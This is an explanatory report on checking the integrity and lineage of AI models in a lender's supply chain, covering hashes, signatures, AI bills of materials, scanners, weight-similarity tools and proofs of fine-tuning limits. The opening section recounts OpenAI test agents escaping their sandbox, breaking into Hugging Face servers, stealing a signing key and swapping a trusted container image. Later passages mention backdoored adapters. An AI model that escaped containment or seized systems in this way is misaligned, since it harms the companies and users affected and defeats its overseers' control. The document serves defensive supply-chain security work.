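In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find solutions to the test. According to OpenAI's report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July and gained full control of at least one. A lender that downloads models from Hugging Face would want to know whether the agents changed any of them.

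On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models and had verified its published software packages and container images (bundles of software ready to run on a server) as clean. A fuller report followed on 27 July. In a summary quoted by Schneier in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face said that the only customer content the attacking agents had accessed was five datasets, and that the breach had affected no customer-facing models.

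These are Hugging Face's findings about its own systems, although it worked with outside forensic specialists. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the 27 July report, noted that the findings had not yet been independently confirmed. The agents gained write access to Hugging Face's source code, and OpenAI reports that they modified a private repository and proposed a change to it. Someone closed the proposal and deleted the branch before the change reached production. This is hard to reconcile with noze's summary, which says Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes or branches. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes the finding more narrowly, saying that no unauthorised software change shipped, which is consistent with OpenAI's account.

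A lender that relied on the hub's own checksums would have had no independent way to confirm any of this. A hub calculates a checksum, a hash used to check a download, from whatever file it stores. The checksum reveals corruption during the download, but if someone replaces the stored file, the hub can publish a correct checksum for the replacement.

An attacker doesn't necessarily need to breach the hub to replace a file, either. On 10 July one of the agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Anyone else who found them could presumably have uploaded a changed model under those users' names. Hugging Face's servers would then have shown an authorised upload with a matching checksum, and no sign of tampering.

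A lender that approved its base model in June and recorded the hashes can hash its copy again and compare the results. A lender that first downloaded the model on 12 July has no earlier hash of its own. It could check the developer's signature, if there is one, or compare hashes with someone who downloaded the same version before the break-in.

### Replaced files, stolen keys and poisoned originals

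A file that passes verification at download can change before the server loads it. Agents did something similar on OpenAI's own systems in the July incident, when they substituted a container image they controlled for a trusted one, under the same name, in Artifactory, a program that stores copies of software packages. OpenAI found no evidence that any other task ran the agents' image, but any task that requested the trusted image by name could have received the agents' image instead. Someone could replace an adapter in a lender's registry or a hosting company's local storage in the same way.

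Google recommends verifying a model when someone uploads it to a hub, when someone selects it for deployment, and when it becomes the starting point for more training. The lender should add a check each time a server loads the model. A model with 70 billion weights stored at 16 bits each is 140 gigabytes, and hashing it at 2 gigabytes a second takes 70 seconds. That delay is minor for a server that starts once a week, but a server that starts whenever demand rises may keep customers waiting, so engineers will be tempted to switch the check off.

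Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that validates signed models in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers. The files must also stay unchanged between the check and the loading, because another program with write access to the same storage could replace them in those few seconds. To prevent this, the lender can copy the files to read-only storage, then verify and load them from there. On rented servers, the hosting company runs the check, and the lender must trust the company's report of the result unless the hardware provides evidence of what it loaded.

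A valid signature doesn't show that a model is current. Last year's credit assistant still has a valid signature from the lender, so if someone moves the registry's "production" label back to it, it will pass a check that verifies only the signature. The server should accept only the hash of the manifest that the lender currently approves, and the lender must protect the setting that holds this hash as carefully as it protects the files.

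Stolen keys defeat the check more completely. According to noze, the agents found a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, and could then create valid tokens themselves. That key controlled access to systems, not models, but a stolen model-signing key would similarly let an intruder put a valid signature on a tampered adapter. Sigstore leaves no long-lived key to steal, but an intruder who takes over the build server or an engineer's account can still sign, and the extra signature will go unnoticed unless someone checks the log. The lender can make this harder by requiring signatures from both the build server and the validation team, so that one compromised account is not enough.

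None of this helps if the model was harmful when the lender signed it. Google says that signing lets every user trust the model if the training infrastructure is trustworthy, but a lender that hires a contractor can't easily confirm that the contractor's infrastructure is. If the contractor had delivered an adapter like Lelle's poisoned one and the lender had approved it, the complete manifest would have flagged any later change to the adapter, even one that removed the backdoor.

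## AI bills of materials and the tools that generate and scan them

The lender's signed manifest lists the approved files, but not the contractor's training data or which other systems in the company use the same base model. An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) can record all of this. Suppose the base model's developer announces that it trained one release on corrupted data. If the lender keeps an up-to-date AI-BOM for every system, it can search them for that release and find, say, a fraud model that another team built on it two years ago. Otherwise, someone has to email every team and rely on their answers being accurate.

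AI-BOMs grew out of the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the packages in a program, including packages nested inside other packages. An ordinary SBOM would cover the credit assistant's serving software but might omit its adapter and system prompt, the parts that matter most. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), a baseline from the US cybersecurity agency and 17 partner organisations, lets SBOM authors leave out files that aren't code, which arguably include adapters and system prompts.

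### The G7 minimum elements

On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published a list of fifty fields that an AI-BOM should contain, grouped into seven clusters.

| Cluster | Fields | What it would cover for the credit assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the AI-BOM, when, and with which tool |
| System-level properties | 9 | The assistant's components and how an application passes through them |
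| Models | 13 | The base model and the adapter |
| Datasets | 10 | The past applications the contractor trained on |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the assistant, and a link to a list of hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Access controls, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Results of security tests, and measures such as uptime |

The models cluster is the most useful for noticing a substitution. Besides the model's name and version, it has a field for identifiers, codes that software can look up, such as a package address. The producer field accepts several entries, so the lender can list both the base model's developer and the contractor. Another field covers training methods, including fine-tuning, and can be filled with just a link to the developer's documentation. One field holds the model's hash, and another holds the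 name of the algorithm that produced it.

The models cluster has no separate field for lineage, meaning which model a given model descends from. Lineage belongs in the general description, along with capabilities and known weaknesses. A person can easily read "fine-tuned from release 2.1" there, but software searching many AI-BOMs for descendants of release 2.1 may miss it. An author can also record lineage in the metadata cluster's dependency field, which can show that one component derives largely from another.

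The definition of the hash field doesn't make clear which file to hash. It refers to an "executable component artifact", a phrase also used in CISA's baseline for ordinary software. The G7 group's example is a hash of the weights, the model file "or other model related artifacts". One supplier could fill in the field with a hash of the weights, and another with a hash of only the configuration file. The lender should therefore ask for a hash of every file, or of a manifest that covers them all.

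If the author of an AI bill of materials has no access to the model file, as when a company uses a model only through a vendor's API, they should record the hash as unknown. This is better than copying a hash from the vendor's website, because "unknown" shows readers that nobody has checked the file.

None of the fifty fields is specifically for a system prompt, although an author could list the prompt among the system's components. The working group also considered, but left out, a field for how much a system may decide without a human, which would have helped readers judge the damage a compromise could do.

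The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group states that the elements are voluntary and create no standard or legal requirement. It adds that an AI-BOM alone is not enough to make the supply chain more secure, and that organisations need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners and to published security warnings.

Specialists welcomed the list but had different reservations about it. In CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*, Dmitry Raidman of the security company Cybeats estimated that it covers 80% to 90% of what is needed and said it provides a baseline where none existed, but he thought it did too little about what happens while a system is running. Daniel Bardenstein of Manifest Cyber called it a strong step towards agreement but worried about how easily organisations could put it into practice. Both men have built AI-BOM generators, so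 they have practical experience and a commercial interest in wide adoption.

Allan Friedman, who worked on SBOMs in several US government roles, told CyberScoop that the G7 document was good but probably mislabelled as a minimum, because nobody has to fill in its fields. Friedman and Leiserson (2026) develop this objection in the policy memo *Driving AI Transparency*, arguing that the US government's 2021 list for ordinary SBOMs, unlike the G7 list, set a minimum. They also consider some G7 fields too open-ended to compare across suppliers. For "security controls", one supplier might write two words and another forty pages.

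They propose a shorter set for models: name, version, identifiers, an integrity reference (a hash or equivalent), licence, supplier, origin, lineage and supporting documents. The supplier is whoever provided the model to the buyer, and the origin is the organisation that created it. If the lender downloads a quantised copy that a volunteer packaged, the developer is the origin and the volunteer is the supplier. The G7 group defines a model's producer as its originator or manufacturer, so a bill's author might name only the developer, even though the volunteer was the last to handle the weights.

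Friedman's objection matters most when the lender writes a contract. A contractor could promise an AI-BOM that follows the G7 list and then omit the hash and the training data. The lender can prevent this by naming the fields it requires, though Friedman and Leiserson warn that suppliers' costs will rise if every customer asks for different fields.

### An entry for the credit assistant

According to CISA, the two widely used formats for SBOMs are CycloneDX and SPDX, and both now have extensions for AI. In CycloneDX, a model is a component like any other, with its details inside the component's entry. A short version for the lender's base model and adapter might look like this, with invented names and shortened hashes:

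```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "base",
      "name": "example-base",
      "version": "2.1",
      "supplier": { "name": "Base developer" },
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c...07e1" }]
    },
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "adapter",
      "name": "credit-assistant-adapter",
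      "version": "1.4",
      "supplier": { "name": "Contractor" },
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "41ab...c95d" }]
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [{ "ref": "adapter", "dependsOn": ["base"] }]
}
```

The base model consists of several files, so its entry would contain the hash of its signed manifest. The last line records that the adapter needs this particular base. If the lender merges the two and quantises the result, it has to add a third entry with the quantised model's hash. Otherwise the file on the server will not match any entry in the AI-BOM.

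SPDX describes models and datasets as packages and records the connections between them as separate statements, such as "the adapter depends on the base". Either format can hold the names, versions, licences and hashes that the lender needs. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format, so the lender shouldn't need to reject a contractor's AI-BOM for using the other format.

In *TAIBOM*, which proposes an alternative to SPDX and CycloneDX, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) are more critical of both formats. They write that SPDX treats datasets as ordinary external files, without distinguishing training data from test data. CycloneDX can list a dataset with its hash, they say, but has no systematic way to connect a particular version of the data to the model trained on it. More broadly, they object that neither format cryptographically links a model's weights to claims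 about how they were produced. This gap is partly due to how people use the formats, since a CycloneDX file can include a link to signed evidence.

Some fields will stay empty, and CISA asks AI-BOM authors to distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding. The lender would mark the base model's training data as unknown. If the contractor wrote the AI-BOM and kept its training data secret, it would have to mark the data as withheld, and the lender could demand the data or reject the AI-BOM as incomplete. Friedman and Leiserson expect many such gaps because the largest commercial developers often treat training data and lineage as trade secrets.

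### Tying a claim to evidence

A contractor can put false information in an AI-BOM and still sign it. CISA treats accuracy and completeness as separate questions that checking a signature can't settle. The lender would therefore want evidence for the contractor's claim to have trained the model on 10,000 approved loan files.

Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, get this evidence by having a separate platform train the model. The contractor uploads a dataset, a starting model and some settings, but cannot run its own code on the training machines. The platform then does the following:

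1. It loads the uploaded files into an isolated container and trains the model by a fixed procedure.
2. It notes the settings, the software environment and the resources used.
3. It hashes the inputs and outputs and writes the hashes into a signed record, using in-toto, an open framework for documenting each step in producing software.
4. It writes an AI-BOM in CycloneDX format that refers to this record, and signs it with the platform's key.

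The lender could check that the hash of the adapter it received matches the one in the record. If the contractor had trained the adapter again elsewhere, the hashes would differ. The record also identifies the exact dataset used for training. This would help even though the platform doesn't look for poisoned data. Lelle's backdoored adapter came from fewer than 600 training examples. One person could read a dataset that small in a day or two, and a signed hash would prevent the contractor from later passing off a cleaned-up version as the original. Reading a million examples is impossible, so for a dataset that large the hash would mainly help an investigation after something had gone wrong.

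Vandendriessche and colleagues measured the overhead of generating an AI-BOM on a single machine with a consumer graphics card. Generation took about 0.4 seconds whether training took 13 seconds or nearly four minutes, and the resulting file was small compared with the models and datasets. Hashing a large language model would take longer, but still very little time compared with training it.

They also write that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to every file, but they do not report how many changes they tried or how many it caught. Those counts would add little, because a hash comparison will almost certainly expose an altered file. Whether someone could make the platform sign a false record is more important, and they analysed possible attacks but did not test them. An intruder who broke out of the container or stole the signing key could undermine the records. The lender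 therefore has to trust the platform's operator, software and login system instead of the contractor.

The prototype would not yet help with the credit assistant. It can train only certain models that classify items or predict numbers from tables and images, so it might produce a card-fraud model but not an adapter for a language model. It also covers only training, so the contractor or the lender could still change the model when merging, quantising or deploying it.

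Safronov and colleagues instead use signed statements about each component that refer to one another. For the credit assistant, the contractor would sign a statement giving the dataset's hash and another for the training code. A statement about the adapter would refer to both, and the lender's statement about the running system would refer to the adapter and the serving software. Someone checking the assistant could follow these references back to the dataset and verify each hash along the way.

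If researchers found a security flaw in a training library, the lender could also follow the references in reverse, from the library to the models the contractor had trained with it, and then to the lender's own systems that used those models. An ordinary SBOM for the running system might not list the library, because the contractor needed it only during training.

*TAIBOM* reports no experiment. Safronov and colleagues compare their design with SPDX, CycloneDX and model cards (the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models) in four situations: declaring training data, detecting poisoned data, detecting tampering and tracing security flaws. Their design did best in all four, but they chose the situations and judged the results themselves. The claim about poisoned data also needs qualifying, because a hash can reveal that someone changed a dataset after its owner signed it,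 but not that someone had poisoned it before then.

They acknowledge that the whole chain depends on trustworthy data providers, signers and signing systems. They also have not worked out how to withdraw a statement after someone discovers that a component was compromised. Until they do, a poisoned dataset could keep its valid signature, and so could everything that refers to it.

### How scanners build and check a list

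Few companies could keep AI-BOMs up to date by hand, because developers can add a model with one line of code. A scanner searches for models and writes the list automatically. It needs to look in several places:

- **Source code.** The scanner looks for commands that load a model or call a vendor's API.
- **Containers.** It reads the records of installed packages and looks for files in common model formats.
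- **Registries.** It collects each model's name, version and labels, including the one that marks a model for production.
- **Public hubs.** It retrieves a model's description, licence and other metadata from sites such as Hugging Face.

Each source is incomplete. A search of the source code will miss a model whose name the program reads from a settings file when it starts. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that also monitors the program while it runs, records which packages and models it loads, and hashes the model file. This catches models that a code search would miss, but only in programs where someone has installed the tool.

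Metadata from a hub has a different weakness, because the publisher wrote most of it. Vandendriessche and colleagues point out that ALOHA, a tool that generates AI-BOMs from Hugging Face pages, depends on the uploaded model matching its description. ALOHA therefore cannot detect a substituted model.

After building the list, the scanner can make three comparisons:

| What the scanner compares | With what | What a difference suggests |
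|---|---|---|
| Names and versions | An allowlist of approved models | Someone is using an unauthorised model or version |
| Software packages | Databases of known vulnerabilities | A package needs updating or removing |
| The hash of the file it found | The hash in the approved AI-BOM | Someone has replaced or altered the file |

Only the hash comparison tests a file's contents, and only if the scanner calculates the hash from the file. Some tools may copy the hash from the registry's records instead. With such a tool, an adapter replaced by an intruder would pass all three comparisons if its record were left unchanged.

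The lender can also require a model to pass these comparisons before it starts, which engineers call an admission check. The server would refuse to load the credit assistant if its AI-BOM lacked a valid signature, the adapter wasn't on the allowlist, or the file's hash didn't match. The lender could reasonably accept unknown hashes only for a short list of named outside services. Blocking all unknown hashes would stop every service that uses a vendor's API, but if the server accepted them all, someone with permission to sign AI-BOMs could get around the check by replacing the adapter's hash with "unknown".

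There is little published evidence on how accurate scanners are. Radanliev and colleagues report that 96.2% of the vulnerabilities their tool matched to software packages were correct matches. At that rate, a report with 100 warnings would contain about four false ones. This figure, known as precision, doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities the tool missed. It also doesn't measure how often a scanner finds a hidden model or a swapped adapter, which matters more to the lender. Radanliev and colleagues ran the main test in a simulated research environment on a model that predicts cancer outcomes, so a bank's mixture of old systems, notebooks and vendor services could well be harder to scan.

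They also cite earlier findings that different SBOM generators often produce different lists from the same input. If the lender scans with one tool in May and another in June, the lists may differ even if nobody has changed anything. CISA and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group ask authors to record the name and version of the tool they used, which makes such false alarms easier to spot.

### How complete the lists are

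The lender's AI-BOM depends partly on information from whoever published the base model. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) examined how much of this information is available on Hugging Face in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. They collected records of 2.9 million public models and generated an AI-BOM for each of the 97,940 that had more than 100 downloads. The tool they used, from the software security non-profit OWASP, reads a model's public page and writes a CycloneDX file.

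The tool also scores each AI-BOM out of 100. In each of five categories, it multiplies the maximum points by the fraction of expected fields that are present.

| Category | Maximum points | Average share of points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Fields required by the format | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 20 | 40% |
| Model identity and licence | 20 | 82% |
| Model card | 30 | 20% |
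| Links to code, papers and other sources | 10 | 68% |

These averages add up to about 57 points. The tool then deducts up to a quarter of the total for missing important fields, which lowers the mean to 54.3. No model scored above 68.7.

The AI-BOMs nearly always identified the model but often left out how the developer made it. Every one had a name and version, and 73% had a licence. Only 39% named a dataset, 25% gave any training settings, 17% described technical limitations and 10% included a safety assessment. Almost all had a description and would have passed a lender's check that the field was filled in, but Erfan and colleagues found that only 211 of the 97,940 contained more than placeholder text.

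Several fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were missing from every AI-BOM. The tool probably failed to extract some of what publishers wrote, since it is unlikely that none of nearly 98,000 publishers described intended use. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limitations may have affected the results. The scores therefore depend on both what publishers wrote and how well the tool extracted it. A lender could improve on these scores by filling in missing fields by hand from the base model's page.

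A high score is also weak evidence that the weights are genuine. The five categories, as Erfan and colleagues describe them, measure documentation and do not check any file against a trusted hash. Many of the highest-scoring models were quantised copies in the GGUF format. A volunteer who packaged such a copy and reused the original developer's documentation would presumably score well, even if he had altered the weights.

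### What a scan finds

Scans are good at finding models that nobody approved. Suppose an analyst on the lender's fraud team downloads a small model to sort suspicious applications and uses it in a nightly script. A scan of the team's code and containers should find the model, and checking it against the allowlist will show that it is unauthorised. The analyst probably meant no harm, but nobody has tested the model or recorded where it came from. The scan will miss the model if the script runs on a laptop that the scanner doesn't cover.

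A scan can also find a changed version. If an engineer moves the registry's "production" label from adapter 1.4 to 1.5 before the validation team has approved 1.5, the version number will no longer match the allowlist. If an intruder replaces the file but keeps the number 1.4, only a hash comparison will reveal the change, and that comparison isn't possible if the AI-BOM lists the adapter's hash as unknown.

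Bills of materials have been used longest to deal with compromised software. In 2026, attackers compromised a release of LiteLLM, an open-source program that lets applications call many companies' models through one interface. Suppose the credit assistant's serving software used LiteLLM. On the day of the compromised release, a scan would have listed its name and version like any other package's, and an allowlist that accepted all new versions would have allowed it. Once someone published a warning, the lender could have searched its AI-BOMs for that release and found every affected system in minutes.

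The search works only if the AI-BOMs list indirect dependencies. Another package could have installed LiteLLM without the lender's engineers choosing it. CISA asks authors to include these dependencies because it wants recipients to be able to conclude that a vulnerability doesn't affect them if the component isn't listed. If the list is incomplete, they could wrongly conclude that they are unaffected.

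Removing the compromised release may not end the incident. While it was running, it might have had access to the model files or to passwords for the lender's registry. The lender would need to replace those passwords, hash its models again and check whether anyone had changed the registry in the meantime. The lender can use an AI-BOM to identify which systems to examine, but it doesn't record what an attacker did there.

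### What a scan misses

An AI-BOM can be correct in every field even if the contractor put a backdoor into the adapter before delivery. More generally, Friedman and Leiserson write that an AI-BOM lists what a system contains but cannot fully capture how it behaves. They add that behaviour may also depend on documents a model retrieves or other programs it calls while running, which a list made before deployment would not cover.

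False declarations can also pass a scan, because the scanner will find them in the right place and format. The contractor might declare that he trained the adapter on the lender's past applications when he also used a competitor's files, or that he started from release 2.1 when he used a modified copy. A signed training record like *AIBoMGen*'s could expose some false claims, and comparing weights can test whether a model descends from its declared base. But few suppliers are likely to provide such records yet, and many claims about data would be hard to check even with them.

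Models behind a vendor's API are the least visible. If the lender bought its credit assistant as an online service, a scan of its code would find the vendor's address and the name of the model requested. The vendor could supply its own AI-BOM, but the lender would have no file to compare with it. Online services also change often, and CISA warns that issuing a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the company that makes a service and the company that runs it. If the vendor replaced the weights but kept the model name, the lender's entry would not change, because its hash would still be marked "unknown".

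## Comparing a model's weights with its approved base

The contractor's AI-BOM might describe the credit assistant as release 2.1 of a named base model with a rank-16 adapter merged into it. If the lender has the weights of both the base and the finished model, it can check whether the finished model was built from release 2.1 and whether the contractor changed the base only as the contract allowed. The lender can't check either by comparing hashes, because even an authorised merge changes the hashes of the files it modifies.

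### An undeclared base

Suppliers don't always disclose which base model they used. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2. The announcement didn't mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor confirmed this after users noticed references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation. A Cursor vice-president said the base accounted for about a quarter of the computing that went into the final model.

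Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that Moonshot said a commercial partnership covered the use, so this was a failure of disclosure rather than a theft. But if someone had found a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, customers searching their AI-BOMs for Kimi would have missed Composer 2. Licence terms can also depend on a model's lineage. A user in the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* quoted a clause in Kimi's licence that requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently.

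Users recognised the base model from an internal model name in Cursor's API data. They couldn't compare weights because Cursor provides access to its models without sharing the files. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the successor, Composer 2.5, as available through Cursor's editor. A lender that wants to test a supplier's claim about a model's lineage therefore has to ask for the weights in its contract.

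### Signals that survive fine-tuning

In April 2026 Cisco, a networking and security company, released the Model Provenance Kit, a free tool that estimates whether two models share an origin. It can compare two models directly or search about 150 base models for those most closely related to a given model. The lender would use the direct comparison, with release 2.1 as the second model.

A tool like this needs a definition of descent. In a separate post, Cisco counts a model as a descendant if someone made it from another model by further training, quantising, merging, copying or distilling (training a new model to imitate the original's outputs). A shared architecture, tokenizer or training dataset is not enough. Open LLaMA, for example, has the same architecture and tokenizer as Meta's Llama 2, but its developers trained it from scratch.

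The kit starts with the configuration files, which give details such as the number and size of the layers. This takes milliseconds, but many developers use the same designs, so the result is often ambiguous. The kit then calculates five signals from the weights. Some use embeddings, the rows of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the model. One uses the normalisation layers, which are short lists of numbers that rescale intermediate results.

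| Signal | What the kit compares | Why it can still identify the base |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | How closely selected tokens' embeddings resemble one another within each model | Each training run produces its own pattern, and adapters usually leave embeddings alone |
| Embedding norm distribution | The spread of the embeddings' lengths | The lengths reflect how often words occurred in the original training text |
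| Norm layer fingerprint | The numbers in the normalisation layers | Fine-tuning barely moves them |
| Layer energy profile | The overall size of the weights in each layer, from first to last | Small changes hardly affect a layer's total |
| Weight-value cosine | The weights in corresponding layers | Fine-tuning makes small changes to large existing values |

The direct comparison of weights uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers in the same proportions and close to 0 for unrelated lists. If fine-tuning moves each weight in a 4,096 by 4,096 block up or down at random by about 5% of the typical weight's size, the cosine similarity between the old and new blocks is still about 0.999. For two independently trained blocks of that size, it would typically be about 0.0002 above or below 0 by chance.

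However, Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* documentation describes this signal as a comparison of statistical summaries of each layer, not of the weights themselves. Unrelated models could have fairly similar summaries, so the gap may be narrower in practice.

The kit combines the five signals into an identity score between 0 and 1, leaving out any it can't calculate. It also reports how similar the tokenizers are, but doesn't include this in the score because unrelated models often share a tokenizer.

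### How far to trust a match

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related pairs of models and 56 unrelated pairs, treating a score above 0.70 as a match. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports an accuracy of 96.4%. The other published rates imply that the kit found 52 of the 55 related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. It recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantised copy, including those another organisation had released under a new name. The credit assistant has a merged adapter and 4-bit weights, so it should be an easy case.

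Cisco attributes all four errors, three missed relatives and one false match, to extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers of half the width, or rebuilding a model's vocabulary. That explains the missed relatives better than the false match. If the usual rate of false matches were one in 56, comparing a model with all 150 in the database would produce two or three false matches. The true rate is probably lower, because Cisco deliberately included unrelated models that were easy to confuse.

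The accuracy may also be overstated because Cisco apparently measured it on the same 111-pair benchmark that, according to the documentation, it used to decide how much each signal should count. Accuracy could be lower on new pairs. The types of pair that Cisco lists also don't include models whose makers had altered the weights to hide their origin.

The lender should also check how the kit reached its verdict, and look at the identity score whatever that verdict is. If the configuration files match closely enough, the kit reports a "Confirmed Match" regardless of the weights, even though architectural similarity is insufficient evidence under Cisco's own definition. A contractor could have started from a different model of the same design, and the configuration would still match. The kit did separate Open LLaMA from Llama 2, so it evidently doesn't treat every shared design as a match.

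In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the kit to 37 models from NVIDIA's Nemotron family, using only the identity score. NVIDIA's documentation names each model's base. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184 and counted how many belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family, which made up 12.0% of the catalogue.

| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Models | Average share of Qwen among the 15 nearest | Range |
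|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22 | 20.9% | 7–33% |
| NVIDIA's own | 9 | 11.9% | 7–33% |
| Meta's Llama | 6 | 0% | 0% |

The averages follow the documented lineage, but the ranges for Qwen and NVIDIA bases are the same, so this share could not have identified an individual model's base. Comparing a model directly with its supposed parent is a more specific test. Even then, Chang and colleagues regard similar weights as a reason to investigate further, not proof of descent. Cisco's definition requires documentation that names the parent, a direct check of the files or an authoritative outside analysis. Without one of these, Cisco treats the models as unrelated, because a false claim of descent could lead to an unfounded licensing accusation. If the base were unconfirmed, the lender would have reason to hold the delivery and ask the contractor for evidence.

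A strong match rules out a different base, but the contractor could still have tampered with the approved one. PoisonGPT would presumably have matched the genuine GPT-J-6B almost perfectly.

### Measuring the contractor's changes

The lender can measure the changes by calculating the drift Δ = W\* − W₀ for each block. A contract could limit the drift in three ways:

| Limit | Definition | Typical use |
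|---|---|---|
| Norm | The square root of the sum of the squared entries of Δ | Training that moves many weights slightly |
| Rank | The smallest number of column-times-row products that add up to Δ | LoRA adapters |
| Sparsity | The number of entries of Δ that are not zero | Methods that train only a few weights |

A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 131,072 numbers, only 0.78% of the matrix's 16,777,216. But multiplying the adapter's two smaller matrices produces an update the size of the full matrix, which usually changes nearly every weight. A limit on how many weights may change would therefore reject a legitimate adapter.

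The norm measures the overall size of the drift, regardless of its rank or how many weights changed. If every weight in the block moves by 0.001, the norm is 0.001 × √16,777,216, or about 4.1. Moving a single weight by 4.1 gives the same norm, with a rank of 1 and only one non-zero entry.

If the contractor delivers the adapter as a separate file, the lender can read its maximum rank from the shape of the tables. For a merged model, the lender has to subtract the base and calculate the drift's singular values, which measure the strength of the independent patterns that make it up. A rank-16 adapter should produce at most 16 substantial values. Merging rounds the weights, so the rest will be tiny but not exactly zero, and the lender needs to set a threshold below which values count as zero.

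The same subtraction can show why two merges of one adapter have different hashes. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.0001 apart. If weights of that size never differ by more than about 0.0001 between the two files, rounding is the likely cause, but a difference of 0.01 in a few of them is too large to come from rounding.

Quantisation makes these measurements much less useful. Suppose a block's weights lie between −0.06 and 0.06, and a 4-bit format rounds each one to one of 16 evenly spaced values. The rounding alone would create a drift with a norm of about 9.5, more than twice the 4.1 in the earlier example, so a weak additional change could easily go unnoticed. The lender should measure the drift before quantising, then rely on a signed record of the conversion.

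### Proving the limits without revealing the weights

A contractor may refuse to hand over the fine-tuned weights because they are a trade secret. The cryptographic proofs that Shang and colleagues developed are meant for this situation:

1. The base model's developer publishes a commitment to the base weights. This is a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them, so nobody can substitute others later.
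2. The lender sets a limit for each block, such as a rank of 8.
3. The contractor fine-tunes the model, publishes a commitment to the new weights and computes a proof that the drift is within the limits.
4. The lender checks the proof against the two commitments, and learns nothing about the new weights except that they comply.

To check the norm, the software generates a random sign, +1 or −1, for every weight in the block. The contractor multiplies each entry of the drift by its sign and adds up the results, a calculation called a random projection. Positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the total's typical size equals the norm. The contractor repeats this with 40 sets of signs, then proves that each total came from the committed weights and lies below a threshold, without revealing the total. The signs depend on the commitments, so he can't simply choose signs that suit him.

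The published threshold looks too high. With 40 totals and the error rate that Shang and colleagues chose, their formula sets it at about 4.4 times the limit on the drift's norm. They report that the check rejected 498 of 500 drifts whose norm was 1.5 times the limit. But if such a drift is spread evenly over the block, each total should have only about a 1 in 300 chance of exceeding the threshold, so 40 totals should catch the drift in about 13% of runs. By the same arithmetic, a drift would have to reach about 2.7 times the limit to be caught 99% of the time. If the whole drift is in one weight, nothing cancels out, and the check would always accept a drift of up to 4.4 times the limit. A lender shouldn't rely on this check to enforce a tight limit until someone has explained why the reported detection rate is so much higher than the calculated one.

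The rank check has a firmer basis. It turns the drift into a polynomial in two variables, X and Y, with the block's entries as coefficients. If the drift has rank 8 or less, this polynomial is the sum of eight products, each of a polynomial in X and a polynomial in Y. The contractor commits to the eight pairs, and the software compares the sum of their products with the drift's polynomial at a random point. If the true rank is higher, the two polynomials differ, and the chance that they agree at that point is less than one in 2²⁴³. In tests, the check rejected all 500 rank-16 drifts that were falsely declared as rank 8.

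The rank check is exact, so rounding could make an honest contractor fail it. Merging in bfloat16 introduces tiny rounding differences that raise the drift's rank far above 8. The contractor would probably have to commit to the unrounded weights, and the lender would then need other evidence that the rounded files came from those weights.

To show that only a few weights changed, the contractor commits to a list of the changed weights and the amount of each change. The software multiplies the weights by random numbers and checks that the declared changes account for the whole difference between the two models. With a limit of 100 changed weights, this check rejected all 500 drifts that altered 500 weights.

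The costs for one block of 4,096 by 4,096 were as follows:

| Limit | Proof size | Time to verify | Time to create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm, with 40 projections | 67 KB | 0.39 ms | 19.2 s |
| Rank of 8 | 2.2 KB | 0.02 ms | 28.6 s |
| 100 changed weights | 15 KB | 0.10 ms | 49.4 s |

Proof size and verification time barely changed as blocks grew from 1,024 by 1,024 to 8,192 by 8,192, but creating a proof took about four times as long each time the side length doubled.

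Shang and colleagues also tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 124 million weights, after fine-tuning it with a rank-8 adapter. They applied the rank limit to the attention blocks, which the adapter had changed, and norm or sparsity limits elsewhere. The complete proof was 1.7 MB, while the drift was 216 MB. The proof took 6.2 minutes to create on one processor core and about a hundredth of a second to verify. When they lowered the limit to rank 4, the software rejected every attention block.

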